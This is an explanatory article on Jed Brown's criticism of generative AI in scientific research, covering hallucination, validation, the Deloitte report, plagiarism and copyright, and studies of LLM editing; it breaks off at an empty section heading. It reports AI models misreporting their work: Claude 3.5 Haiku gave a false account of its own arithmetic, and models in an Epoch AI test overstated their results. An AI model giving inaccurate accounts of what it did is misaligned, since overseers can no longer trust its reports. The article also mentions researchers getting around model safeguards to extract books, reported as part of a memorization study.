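# Jed Brown's criticism of generative AI in scientific research

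## Who Jed Brown is and what Brown objects to

Jed Brown is a computational scientist and an associate professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder. In posts and comments from 2025 and 2026, he has argued that generative AI damages scientific research. He mainly criticizes large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Brown holds that nobody should take an LLM's output as a statement of fact and that writing with one amounts to plagiarism. He also objects to machine-written peer review and to universities signing contracts with AI companies without faculty consent.

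### Brown's work and the record of his views

Brown works on simulation programs, which take equations that describe a physical process, such as the flow of ice or the bending of metal, and compute approximate solutions. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Jed Brown* page, he wrote the Parallel Ice Sheet Model while at the University of Alaska Fairbanks and earned a doctorate at ETH Zürich on computational methods for ice sheets and glaciers. He then worked at Argonne National Laboratory before joining the Boulder faculty in 2015.

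Since 2008 he has also been a developer of PETSc, the Portable Extensible Toolkit for Scientific Computation, which CEED's *PETSc* page describes as a package for solving differential and algebraic equations. To simulate a glacier or an engine part, scientists divide it into many small cells. This turns a few equations about a continuous material into perhaps millions of linked algebraic equations, which PETSc can solve on machines up to the size of a supercomputer. Other researchers have built programs on PETSc for ocean chemistry and the slow movement of the Earth's interior. Brown shared the 2015 SIAM/ACM Prize in Computational Science and Engineering with the rest of the PETSc team. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / jedbrown issue stats* also lists him as a maintainer of libCEED, a library that efficiently evaluates the equations on the cells after another program has created them.

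Attribution is one of two habits of this community that bear on what Brown later says about LLMs. According to the PETSc project's citation advice, a PETSc program run with the right option prints a list of citations for the software and algorithms that the run used. Someone who works that way will notice when credit is missing, and Brown (2025) complained on October 25 that LLM output "does not come with attribution."

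The other habit is to treat people as part of the software. Adams, Balay and colleagues (2022) made this the main point of *The PETSc Community Is the Infrastructure*, which Brown co-authored. In a passage that Farber quotes, they call the "human infrastructure" of people and their interactions "foundational" to software that lasts. Such code stays usable for decades because somebody still understands why it was written that way.

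Brown has made the case against generative AI mostly in short posts. His Bluesky profile links to a Mastodon account on the Hachyderm server. In a Journal of Open Source Software discussion on GitHub on March 4, 2025, he warned that coding assistants reproduce licensed code (jedbrown, 2025). Montgomery (2026) also quoted him in the press as a critic of the University of Colorado Boulder's $2 million contract with OpenAI.

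Third-party sites hold copies of Brown's posts, mostly from September 2025 to January 2026, but often leave out the message he was answering. On September 22, 2025, he called the opening of an abstract "flagrant nonsense," but the copy doesn't show which abstract he meant. On October 10 he discussed "this brittleness" without naming the system. Some of the words in the posts are not his. On September 30 he quoted the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom's line about students as a "captured population." Posts like these show what Brown thinks in general, but they are weak evidence of what he would say about a particular model or paper.

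### What a language model does, and what validation asks

An LLM works on text cut into small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every piece that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "the bar is made of," the piece "steel" might get a probability of 0.4 and "wood" 0.2, with thousands of other pieces sharing the rest. Bender (2026), a linguist who has long criticized claims of machine understanding, similarly writes in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that the system models how word forms are distributed in text and repeatedly outputs likely next ones.

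The probabilities come from training. Developers show the model an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that the piece of text that came next gets a higher probability. They then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks where a computer can check the result. The first stage rewards the model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Since much of what people write is true, a likely continuation is often correct. Researchers disagree about whether a program trained this way holds facts in some internal form, and Brown says it does not.

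Brown applies two checks from his own field to this question. Verification means checking whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use.

A steel bar two meters long and five centimeters square is fixed to a wall at one end, and a load of 1,000 newtons (roughly the weight of a heavy adult) hangs from the other. Textbook beam theory gives the sag at the free end as PL³/3EI, where P is the load, L the length, E the stiffness of steel and I a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. For this bar, the sag is 25.6 millimeters. To verify a simulation program, an engineer checks that it gives the same figure and that its error shrinks at the theoretical rate as the program divides the bar into smaller cells. With many common methods, halving the cell size should cut the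 error to about a quarter.

To validate the model, somebody has to hang the load on a real bar and measure the sag. Suppose the bar sags 31 millimeters, five more than predicted, because the bolts in the wall give a little. The program still solved its equation correctly, but the equation assumes a perfectly rigid wall. The extra five millimeters wouldn't matter in a coat rack but would ruin a laser mount, so an engineer can only call a model valid for a stated use.

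LLMs fit this scheme badly. No equation defines a correct paragraph, so verifying a model's arithmetic reveals almost nothing about whether its answers are right. Engineers must rely almost entirely on validation, which in practice means benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions with scored answers. On October 10, 2025, Brown described two ways to react when a model that scores well turns out to be brittle. Developers can treat the brittleness as an embarrassment and hide it with more training or better prompts. Or they can accept that the model has failed to validate, because the benchmark score "doesn't assess what is implied," and then either narrow its range of uses or redesign it. In Brown's view, science requires them to accept the failure.

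Bender makes a closely related complaint. She writes that claims about what LLMs can do extrapolate from performance on specific, finite test sets, and that these claims lack support without a theory of how the system gets its answers. Simulation does have an advantage here, because although engineers also use models outside the conditions they have measured, a beam model rests on laws of mechanics that hold for bars nobody has tested. There is no comparable theory for predicting how well an LLM with a good test score will perform beyond the test set.

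The standard is reasonable, and it leaves more room for LLMs than Brown does. Engineers routinely use formulas that are fitted to measurements and have little theory behind them, but they stay within the range where the fit has held up. Brown's own remedy of narrowing the range of uses would allow the same for an LLM. A laboratory could test one on a single well-defined job, such as converting data files between formats, and use it only for that job. If Brown wants researchers to refuse even then, Brown needs reasons other than validation.

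### "AI" as a culture

Some of Brown's objections concern the word "AI" itself. On December 22, 2025, he argued that AI is better understood as a culture than as a well-defined technology. He drew on Ali Alkhatib, who studies how algorithmic systems affect people. Alkhatib, quoted on the blog A Working Library, defines AI as "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and toward centralized power. The blog's author sees a similarity to Ursula Franklin, the Canadian physicist who described technology as a practice that includes the organization, procedures and mindset around a machine as well as the machine itself. On this view, a laboratory that adopts a coding assistant also adopts new habits about who reads the code, when work counts as finished, and who answers for mistakes.

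The idea that AI is an ideology predates the current products. *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* appeared in Wired in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

Brown's first practical complaint is that the "AI" label shuts out good classical methods. Brown's research group, the PhyPID Group, works on multigrid methods, among others. These solve a problem on a coarse set of cells to correct the errors left on a fine one, and at their best they keep the amount of computation roughly proportional to the number of unknowns. Improving them can make a simulation much faster, but few people would call that AI. If a funding agency asks for "AI for weather prediction," a team with a better equation solver has to present it as AI or not apply, even if the solver would produce the better forecast.

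Brown's second complaint is that companies with products to sell should not set the vocabulary of science. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, and Bender says it was a marketing term even then, one that covered a mixed set of problems and kept the project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. The label now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend products and generate text. Bender argues that these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose even where some share components, and that grouping them together creates the illusion of one flexible learner. In a laboratory, researchers might then treat the success of a protein-structure program as a reason to let a chatbot write the methods section.

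Brown does not object to fitting models to data. The PhyPID Group combines physical models with statistical methods to infer quantities that are hard to measure directly. For example, glaciologists estimate how slippery the bed under a glacier is from the speed of the ice at the surface. The group's software also computes gradients, which show how a result changes when each input changes. Developers of neural networks use gradients to train them. Brown's University of Colorado Boulder profile, *Brown, Jed*, lists a fall 2025 course that covers least-squares approximation, the standard way to fit a curve to data. This work differs from an LLM because physics determines the form of the model and the fitted numbers have a physical meaning, so a glaciologist can recognize an absurd estimate of friction.

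### Epistemicide

Brown's Bluesky profile includes the words "against epistemicide." Epistemicide means the destruction of ways of knowing, together with the people and institutions that sustain them. Brown applies the term to what AI companies do to scholarship.

The concept of epistemicide comes from the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. doc.surf's *Epistemicide* traces it to a 1998 book, while the magazine Meer traces it to one from 1994. It originally described how colonizers destroyed the knowledge systems of the people they ruled and imposed their own. In *Epistemologies of the South*, Santos ties it to "cognitive injustice," the failure to recognize the different ways of knowing by which people run their lives.

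In Meer's summary of Santos, modern science promoted the destruction to defend its own privileged position, whereas Brown sees scholarship, including modern science, as the victim. In both uses, knowledge depends on communities and can be lost with them even when the documents survive. This could happen with PETSc, where much of the knowledge about which solver suits which problem passes between people when newcomers ask questions and maintainers answer them. If newcomers instead ask a chatbot trained on old answers, the archive remains, but maintainers stop hearing what users struggle with and fewer newcomers become maintainers.

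That mechanism is plausible, but it is very different from the deliberate suppression of whole peoples' knowledge, which makes "epistemicide" a problematic word for it. In *Epistemicide*, a doctoral thesis on African epistemology, Kapatika (2022) observes that writers in many fields have applied the term to quite distinct phenomena, and asks whether inferences drawn from it are still valid. Brown's use stretches the term further. Even if chatbots weaken a software community, it doesn't follow that AI companies are destroying scholarship.

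### What the broad framing makes hard to test

"AI as a culture" has a similar weakness because the definition doesn't distinguish careful use from careless use. It covers both a research group that uses an LLM to draft a file-reading routine and tests every line, and a group that lets an LLM write its conclusions. No result about the file-reading routine would count for or against the claim that AI shifts power to the center. Regulators have had the same problem with a technical definition. AI Myths recounts how a European Union white paper defined AI as technologies combining "data, algorithms and computing power," and how Dutch critics replied that this fits any software ever written.

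Bender, who shares much of Brown's outlook, warns that discussions of AI can become incoherent unless they give a working definition of the term for the purpose at hand. Validation in Brown's own discipline similarly requires a stated system and a stated use, neither of which a culture provides.

A defender could answer that claims about a culture can be tested too. Grants and job advertisements should show whether the label pushes out classical methods, and who signs contracts and who was consulted should show whether authority is moving from faculty to vendors. That is a fair answer, though it requires counts that would not fit in a short post.

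Many of Brown's posts make narrower claims that don't depend on a definition of AI. On October 25, 2025, Brown distinguished plagiarism, which is scholarly misconduct, from copyright infringement, which is a legal matter, and argued that LLMs infringe copyright because they manipulate expression rather than ideas. Researchers can measure how often a given model repeats its training text, and a reader who thinks "AI as a culture" is an empty phrase would still have to take the result into account.

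## Why Brown says language model output cannot be trusted

On September 22, 2025, Brown wrote that an LLM "has no representation of ideas, certainty, or factuality." He argued that hallucination, the usual name for fluent output that is false or invented, is therefore "inherent in every response," including responses that happen to be correct. On December 20 he concluded that output is "never" trustworthy, even when nobody has attacked the system by, for example, hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

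### From mechanism to use

The claim about representation describes how a model works, and researchers can investigate it by examining the model's internal numbers. The word "never" concerns how scientists should use a model's answers, and the mechanism alone doesn't settle that. A printed tide table has no representation of truth, but sailors rely on it because people have long compared such tables with real tides. Representing the truth doesn't make a source trustworthy either, since a skilled liar does it too. To justify "never," Brown also needs evidence about how often LLMs are wrong and how easily readers can notice the errors.

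Other critics also call every output a hallucination. De Vries quotes the blogger Tante, who adds that some output "might accidentally be true." Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* points out that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. This is right about the basic procedure. The model picks a likely next piece of text in the same way whether the sentence turns out true or false, so it can produce a false sentence without malfunctioning.

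"Accidentally" is misleading, though, because a model's accuracy on a fact rises with the number of times the fact appears in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears often, but frequently invent the birthdays of obscure people. And if every output is called a hallucination, researchers need another word for fabrications such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist.

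### Validation and explanation

Brown's argument from validation is a better reason for caution. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 mechanics questions correctly, but only 60 when each "beam" is changed to a "shelf" and the numbers stay the same. The first score must have measured something narrower than skill at mechanics, perhaps familiarity with textbook phrasing. By Brown's standard, the model has failed validation. Training it on the reworded questions would raise its score but would not show whether it could handle another rewording.

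Redesigning a model, one of the two remedies Brown accepts, can work. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK," it answered 2 or 3 across ten trials. It received the word as something like D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right count. If R1 also counted correctly in enough new words, Brown's standard would permit its use for counting letters, which is hard to reconcile with "never."

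On December 30, Brown called "explainable AI" a paradox. The term refers to methods for showing why a model gave a particular answer. If no idea lies behind the answer, asking the model for its reasons only produces more text of the same kind.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a case that partly supports Brown. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly along two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its explanation was that it had carried the one, as children learn to do in school. This was false, so a model's account of itself is poor evidence of how it works. The researchers found the actual method by tracing the model's internal activity, which shows that explanation from outside is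 at least sometimes possible.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to enforce welfare rules. The final report, dated July 4, 2025, cost A$440,000. On August 22, a journalist asked the department about sources in the report that didn't seem to exist. These included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, according to emails the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released.

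In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte explained that its staff had used LLMs near the end of the project to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

Brown commented on October 7 that there was "no reason to presume integrity of statements found between the detected fraud." He wanted Deloitte to repay the whole contract with interest and damages. He also predicted that "fraudulent citation of real refs" would soon replace citations of nonexistent ones.

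Brown was right to refuse the presumption. According to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, Deloitte first assured the department that the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only." The body of the report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. By November, the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought* (2025) had reported 59 possibly inaccurate references, along with nonexistent laws and a misnamed judge. Deloitte had already issued a corrected version in September and maintained that the report's findings and recommendations still stood. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* records another corrected version on February 3, 2026.

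Later events also supported his prediction. A week after he made it, Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported that two academics had questioned why the corrected version cited their work. They were concerned that Deloitte had merely replaced invented sources with real ones that had little or no relevance to welfare compliance. The first version may have had the same fault. According to the journalist's inquiry in August, it gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and cited it in support of modular software design, although Carney's argument was about conditions on welfare.

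The word "fraud" is harder to defend, because fraud involves intent to deceive. The letters describe staff who did not check properly and a firm that was slow to tell its client that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte (2025) apologized and accepted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes." It repaid A$97,587, less than a quarter of the fee. The Australian Greens complained in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) that finance officials would only call the firm's conduct "troubling."

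A reader can refuse to presume that a report is sound without concluding that all of it is false. If Deloitte's account is accurate, people wrote the recommendations, which may be good. Checking should start with the analysis of the system's code, where the department had agreed to the use of a tool based on ChatGPT. A mistake there would be much harder to find than a citation to a book that doesn't exist.

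### Real sources, false claims

A reader can identify an invented book in a minute by searching a library catalog, but it takes longer to discover that a real source doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Brown quoted a ruling in which F. Kay Behm, a federal judge in Michigan, held that the absence of invented cases was no defense. If a brief cites a real case for something the court never decided, somebody has to read the case to find out.

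Brown made a similar point on September 25, in a post that linked to a California court opinion. He asked whether a law clerk who routinely misrepresented legal arguments and cited fraudulent sources would keep the job, and whether an employer would consider the clerk a good deal at a lower wage. The comparison works well for a lawyer who files an LLM's text without reading it, but less well for one who uses an LLM to find possibly relevant cases and then reads them.

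Counts of invented references therefore cover only the easy part of the problem. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The citations appeared in about 50 of the more than 4,800 papers, or about 1%. Peer reviewers had passed all of these papers, in a field whose authors know how LLMs work.

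American Scientist's *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026) uses the word "flooding" for partly or wholly false text, figures and citations, which suggests more than one percent. But GPTZero looked only for sources that do not exist, so its count doesn't measure how often real papers are cited for findings they don't contain. One conference also can't represent all of science.

### Hallucination as a problem of incentives

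Brown's September 22 post attacks the opening of an unnamed abstract and denies that LLMs represent certainty. He may well have had in mind a paper that Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published 18 days earlier. Its abstract opens by comparing models to students who guess when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination without treating it as a permanent property of LLMs.

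Their account begins with the first stage of training, text prediction. They compare generating true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any LLM can do the sorting, since one can look up the probability it assigns to a statement and call the statement valid if that probability is above a threshold. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

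The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The misclassification rate is the share of statements the model wrongly sorts as valid or false when half are valid and half are false. V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text at the threshold.

For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Ordinary training keeps δ small too. So if a model misclassifies 30 percent of birthday statements, roughly 60 percent or more of its output about birthdays will be false, even if the training text contains no errors.

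For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory estimates the hallucination rate from how often each fact appears in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

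Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know," but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that is 10 percent sure of an answer scores better on average by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 0.75, a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses three, and abstaining earns zero. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain.

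Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. Over 4,326 factual questions, this reduced the number of wrong answers but also the number of right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The team concludes that hallucination results from training and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency."

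That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The theory predicts errors after the first stage of training, which is close to what Brown says. To show that errors are avoidable in principle, the 2025 paper describes a system with a database and a calculator that answers a fixed set of questions and otherwise says "I don't know." Brown could accept that example and keep most of his argument, because such a system is trustworthy only if somebody has checked the database.

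The mathematics also has little to do with truth. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the theory, explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that belongs to the body of documents from which the training text comes. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, but not if it repeats a mistake from Wikipedia.

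### Whether models represent truth or certainty

There is direct evidence against Brown's claim that LLMs do not represent certainty. A model is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 percent are correct. OpenAI's measurements, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning. Its probabilities carried information about when it would be wrong, even if users could not see this in its confident prose.

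Marks and Tegmark (2023) found further evidence inside models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, they recorded the internal activity of Llama 2 models processing simple statements, such as which country a city is in. They found a pattern that separated true statements from false ones and carried over to other topics. When they altered the activity along this pattern, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

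Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that comes closer to tracking what information the model has. The model declined by default to answer questions about people, and internal signals for familiar names switched this refusal off. The researchers made up the name Michael Batkin, and the model declined to say which sport he played. When they artificially activated the signals for a known answer, it invented one. Some hallucinations seem to occur when a mechanism for recognizing familiar things misfires.

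However, a familiar claim can be false, as popular myths are. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested methods for reading truth from a model's internal activity and found that the methods failed on cases as basic as adding "not" to a sentence. The methods may have detected something that often accompanies truth in simple statements.

Brown's statement that an LLM has no representation of certainty or factuality is therefore too strong. It is still true that these internal signals are partial and don't let a scientist confirm an arbitrary claim in a new paper. That justifies checking a model's output, but it doesn't support "never."

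### A checked proof and an unchecked write-up

In November 2026, an AI system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The theorem shows that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data can't, for most inputs, get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a certificate from Lean and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

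Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If an LLM writes a plausible step that does not follow, Lean rejects it. Nobody had to trust the model's account of its own proof, so in this respect the case fits Brown's view. The work is divided much as it is in scientific computing. Lean verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, and people have to make sure that this statement is the conjecture they care about.

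The proof is much harder to reconcile with Brown's description of LLM output as "remixing words somewhat out of context and without understanding." Lean can reject bad proofs, but it did not find this one. The process that found it, whatever one calls it, solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve. Someone who refused to look at the output because it came from an LLM would have missed a correct theorem.

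Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026), a research group that studies AI progress, gave models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had a human result to compare with. Without such a result, a scientist working on a new question would have to repeat or closely inspect the experiments.

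Whether an unreliable tool is useful depends on how much work it takes to check its output. Some checks in Brown's own field are quick. If an LLM writes a program to calculate how far a beam sags, an engineer can check it against the textbook formula. The engineer still has to test the cases that matter, but that can take far less time than writing the program. But to find out whether an LLM's summary of 40 papers represents them fairly, a researcher has to read the papers, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

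## What studies show about copying, scientific writing and peer review

On October 28, 2025, Brown called the use of an LLM "non-consensual ghost authorship in a blender." A ghost author writes part of a text without being listed as an author. Ghostwriters usually agree to this and get paid, but few of the people whose writing trained an LLM agreed or were paid. The LLM mixes their work so thoroughly that its user can't name them. If somebody recognizes a passage, the user can honestly claim never to have seen the original. Brown rejects that excuse because the user chose to use what he calls "the plagiarism machine."

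The preprint server arXiv, where many scientists post papers before journals publish them, also holds users responsible. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for authors who submit obviously AI-generated work. 404 Media quoted Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, as saying that authors must answer for any plagiarized content an AI tool puts in their papers. However, the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that authors didn't check the output, which a well-paraphrased idea seldom provides.

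### Plagiarism and copyright

Brown treats plagiarism and copyright infringement as separate charges, and either can occur without the other. A physicist who restates a colleague's idea in new words without credit commits plagiarism but doesn't infringe copyright, because copyright doesn't cover ideas. Posting a scanned textbook online may infringe copyright, but it isn't plagiarism if the author's name is still on the cover.

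On October 25, Brown also doubted that fair use, the American exception that permits some copying, should protect LLM output without attribution. American courts mostly weigh other factors, such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Attribution matters much more to scholars than to judges, so the plagiarism charge is the relevant one for research.

Brown has also shared a petition asking arXiv to let authors decide whether bots may read their papers. That choice would address the "non-consensual" part of his complaint, at least for future papers. It would not remove papers from models already trained on them, and a model trained only on willing authors' work could still fail to credit them.

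### How often models repeat existing text

Brown cites *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that copying happens in ordinary use. The researchers gave 3,696 everyday prompts, including requests for stories, tutorials and recommendation letters, to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They counted a match wherever at least 50 characters in a row, or roughly nine words, also appeared in a large collection of web text. They then calculated the share of each answer that fell inside matches. A 2,000-character answer with two separate 100-character matches would score 10 percent.

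Average overlap ranged from about 7 percent for Gemini 1.5 to 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Overlap was much higher in factual writing than in fiction, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27 percent.

A match of this length doesn't prove plagiarism. One match was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse," which two people might write independently. Others were quotations, some correctly credited. But GPT-4o also produced a fragment about the frequency of microwaves that appeared on only a handful of web pages. Aerni and colleagues acknowledge that the line between common phrases and problematic copying is not clear.

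Two comparisons suggest that stock phrases don't fully explain the overlap. When people wrote stories and explanations for the same prompts, the typical text contained no match. The models' news articles about events from before the end of their training data overlapped with the web almost twice as much as their articles about later events. Memorization, in which a model stores passages from its training text, would produce that difference.

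However, people did some of the most blatant copying. The researchers checked 135 human movie reviews that overlapped at least 80 percent with older text and found that 122 were copies of earlier reviews.

Long matches were rare. About 2.5 percent of the models' texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained a match of 1,000. Telling the models not to copy lowered Llama 3.1's average overlap from around 16 percent to 6 percent, but some copied passages of 600 to 700 characters still appeared. A scientist who publishes unedited LLM text is therefore likely to repeat some short phrases and will occasionally repeat a whole paragraph, with no indication of which one.

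Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested how much of a book a model can reproduce when someone tries to make it do so. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 published books from four commercial models. They counted only passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book and with at most small gaps.

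Researchers recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and all four failed to reproduce even its opening.

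This is strong evidence that the models had stored long passages, but it reveals little about what happens when a scientist asks for help with an introduction. The researchers were deliberately trying to extract the text, and mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized heavily. Even so, most attempts recovered at most 10 percent of the book. Models memorize text more readily when it appears many times in their training data, and few research papers circulate as widely as *Harry Potter*.

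The finding matters more for copyright. Ahmed and colleagues report that by January 2026, American courts had decided two relevant lawsuits and found that training an LLM can be fair use, with limitations. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court had ruled that both the text a model has memorized and the copies it produces can infringe copyright, but the ruling was under appeal. Brown's claim that LLMs are "inherently" infringing was therefore legally contested.

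### Copied ideas

Text-matching software will miss a copied idea that a model has reworded. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for such ideas in 50 AI-written research documents about AI. Thirty-six were new proposals on topics the experts knew well, and 14 were proposals and papers that earlier researchers had presented as examples of what LLMs could do.

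The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one in one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant the document took a significant part of its method from two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4s and 5s as plagiarism and wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check.

Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24 percent of the documents. Six more cases were unconfirmed because the authors couldn't be reached, and counting them would bring the total to 36 percent. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

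The result depends partly on whether experts are looking for copying, since reviewers who aren't can easily miss it. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts who had no reason to suspect copying rated LLM proposals as more novel than human ones, but Gupta and Pruthi's experts gave a 4 or 5 to two of the four proposals that Si's team published as examples. Automated checks also failed to detect copying. The system that generated the new proposals compared them with published papers and discarded only about 1 percent.

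Gupta and Pruthi did not ask the experts to examine human proposals with the same suspicion. Graduate students also reinvent or borrow methods without credit, so the study can't show that LLMs do it more often. It also used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the new proposals. Still, a confirmed rate of 24 percent is high enough that an LLM's research idea needs a serious literature search before anyone submits it.

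The study supports Brown's plagiarism charge better than any count of matching characters does. It also fits poorly with his statement that models manipulate "expression, not ideas," because the method in these documents was copied while the wording was new.

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, explains why outsiders find it hard to tell copying from reasoning. When an LLM produces a proof that its user has never seen, it may have retrieved a close version from its training data or, if none exists there, worked the proof out. The user can't find out which, because the companies behind the major commercial models don't release their training data. Even with the data, a search could miss a version in another language or notation.

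The user may also have supplied the decisive step during the conversation, so Mossel wants anyone who credits an AI system with a discovery to release the full transcript, the model, the training code and a searchable copy of the training data. Developers rarely release the data, the training procedure and the model, but IBM has done so for its Granite models.

Mossel also describes how a false claim of novelty can arise without anybody lying. The user reads in the model's output that a search for the result found nothing, then announces the result as new. He calls this "automated plagiarism" because the missing credit comes from how the system generates text, not from the user's intent. His suggested remedies include longer delays before new papers become public and limits on using scientific work in commercial models until those models attribute their sources reliably. The second remedy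 has much in common with the petition Brown shared.

Mossel expects automated plagiarism to be present in much of the recent literature, but he gives no count. His argument also implies that someone who can't see the training data can't assume either copying or originality. The AI system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is very unlikely to have found a finished proof, though it might have used somebody's technique without credit. But for a modest lemma in an obscure field, the user may have no way to know whether the AI copied it.

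### Whether editing preserves meaning

Many scientists use LLMs only to improve the wording of their own work. This seems to avoid the problem of borrowed ideas, provided the edited text keeps its meaning. Brown disputes the claim that such editing preserves a text's "core content," citing *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026).

In their most relevant experiment, the researchers used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each draft and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three LLMs. To compare the results, they converted each version into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in various directions. The LLMs moved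 them much further, and mostly in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits," which reverses the comparison. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

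A change like that would be a serious error in a paper about a drug trial. The experiment shows that an LLM asked to fix grammar can change the argument, so an author has to compare the two versions sentence by sentence. It doesn't show how often this would happen in drug trial papers, because the essays were opinion pieces by students and the numerical distances probably reflect style as well as meaning.

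Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to an LLM. Roughly half of those 55 let it write much of the text. These heavy users were 69 percent more likely than people without access to submit an essay that took no side. They found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the people who had worked without an LLM.

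The heavy users chose to rely on the LLM, and people with weak opinions may have been more likely to do so, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the tool. Participants who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without access, which suggests that how people use an LLM matters a great deal.

### Polished prose and second-language scientists

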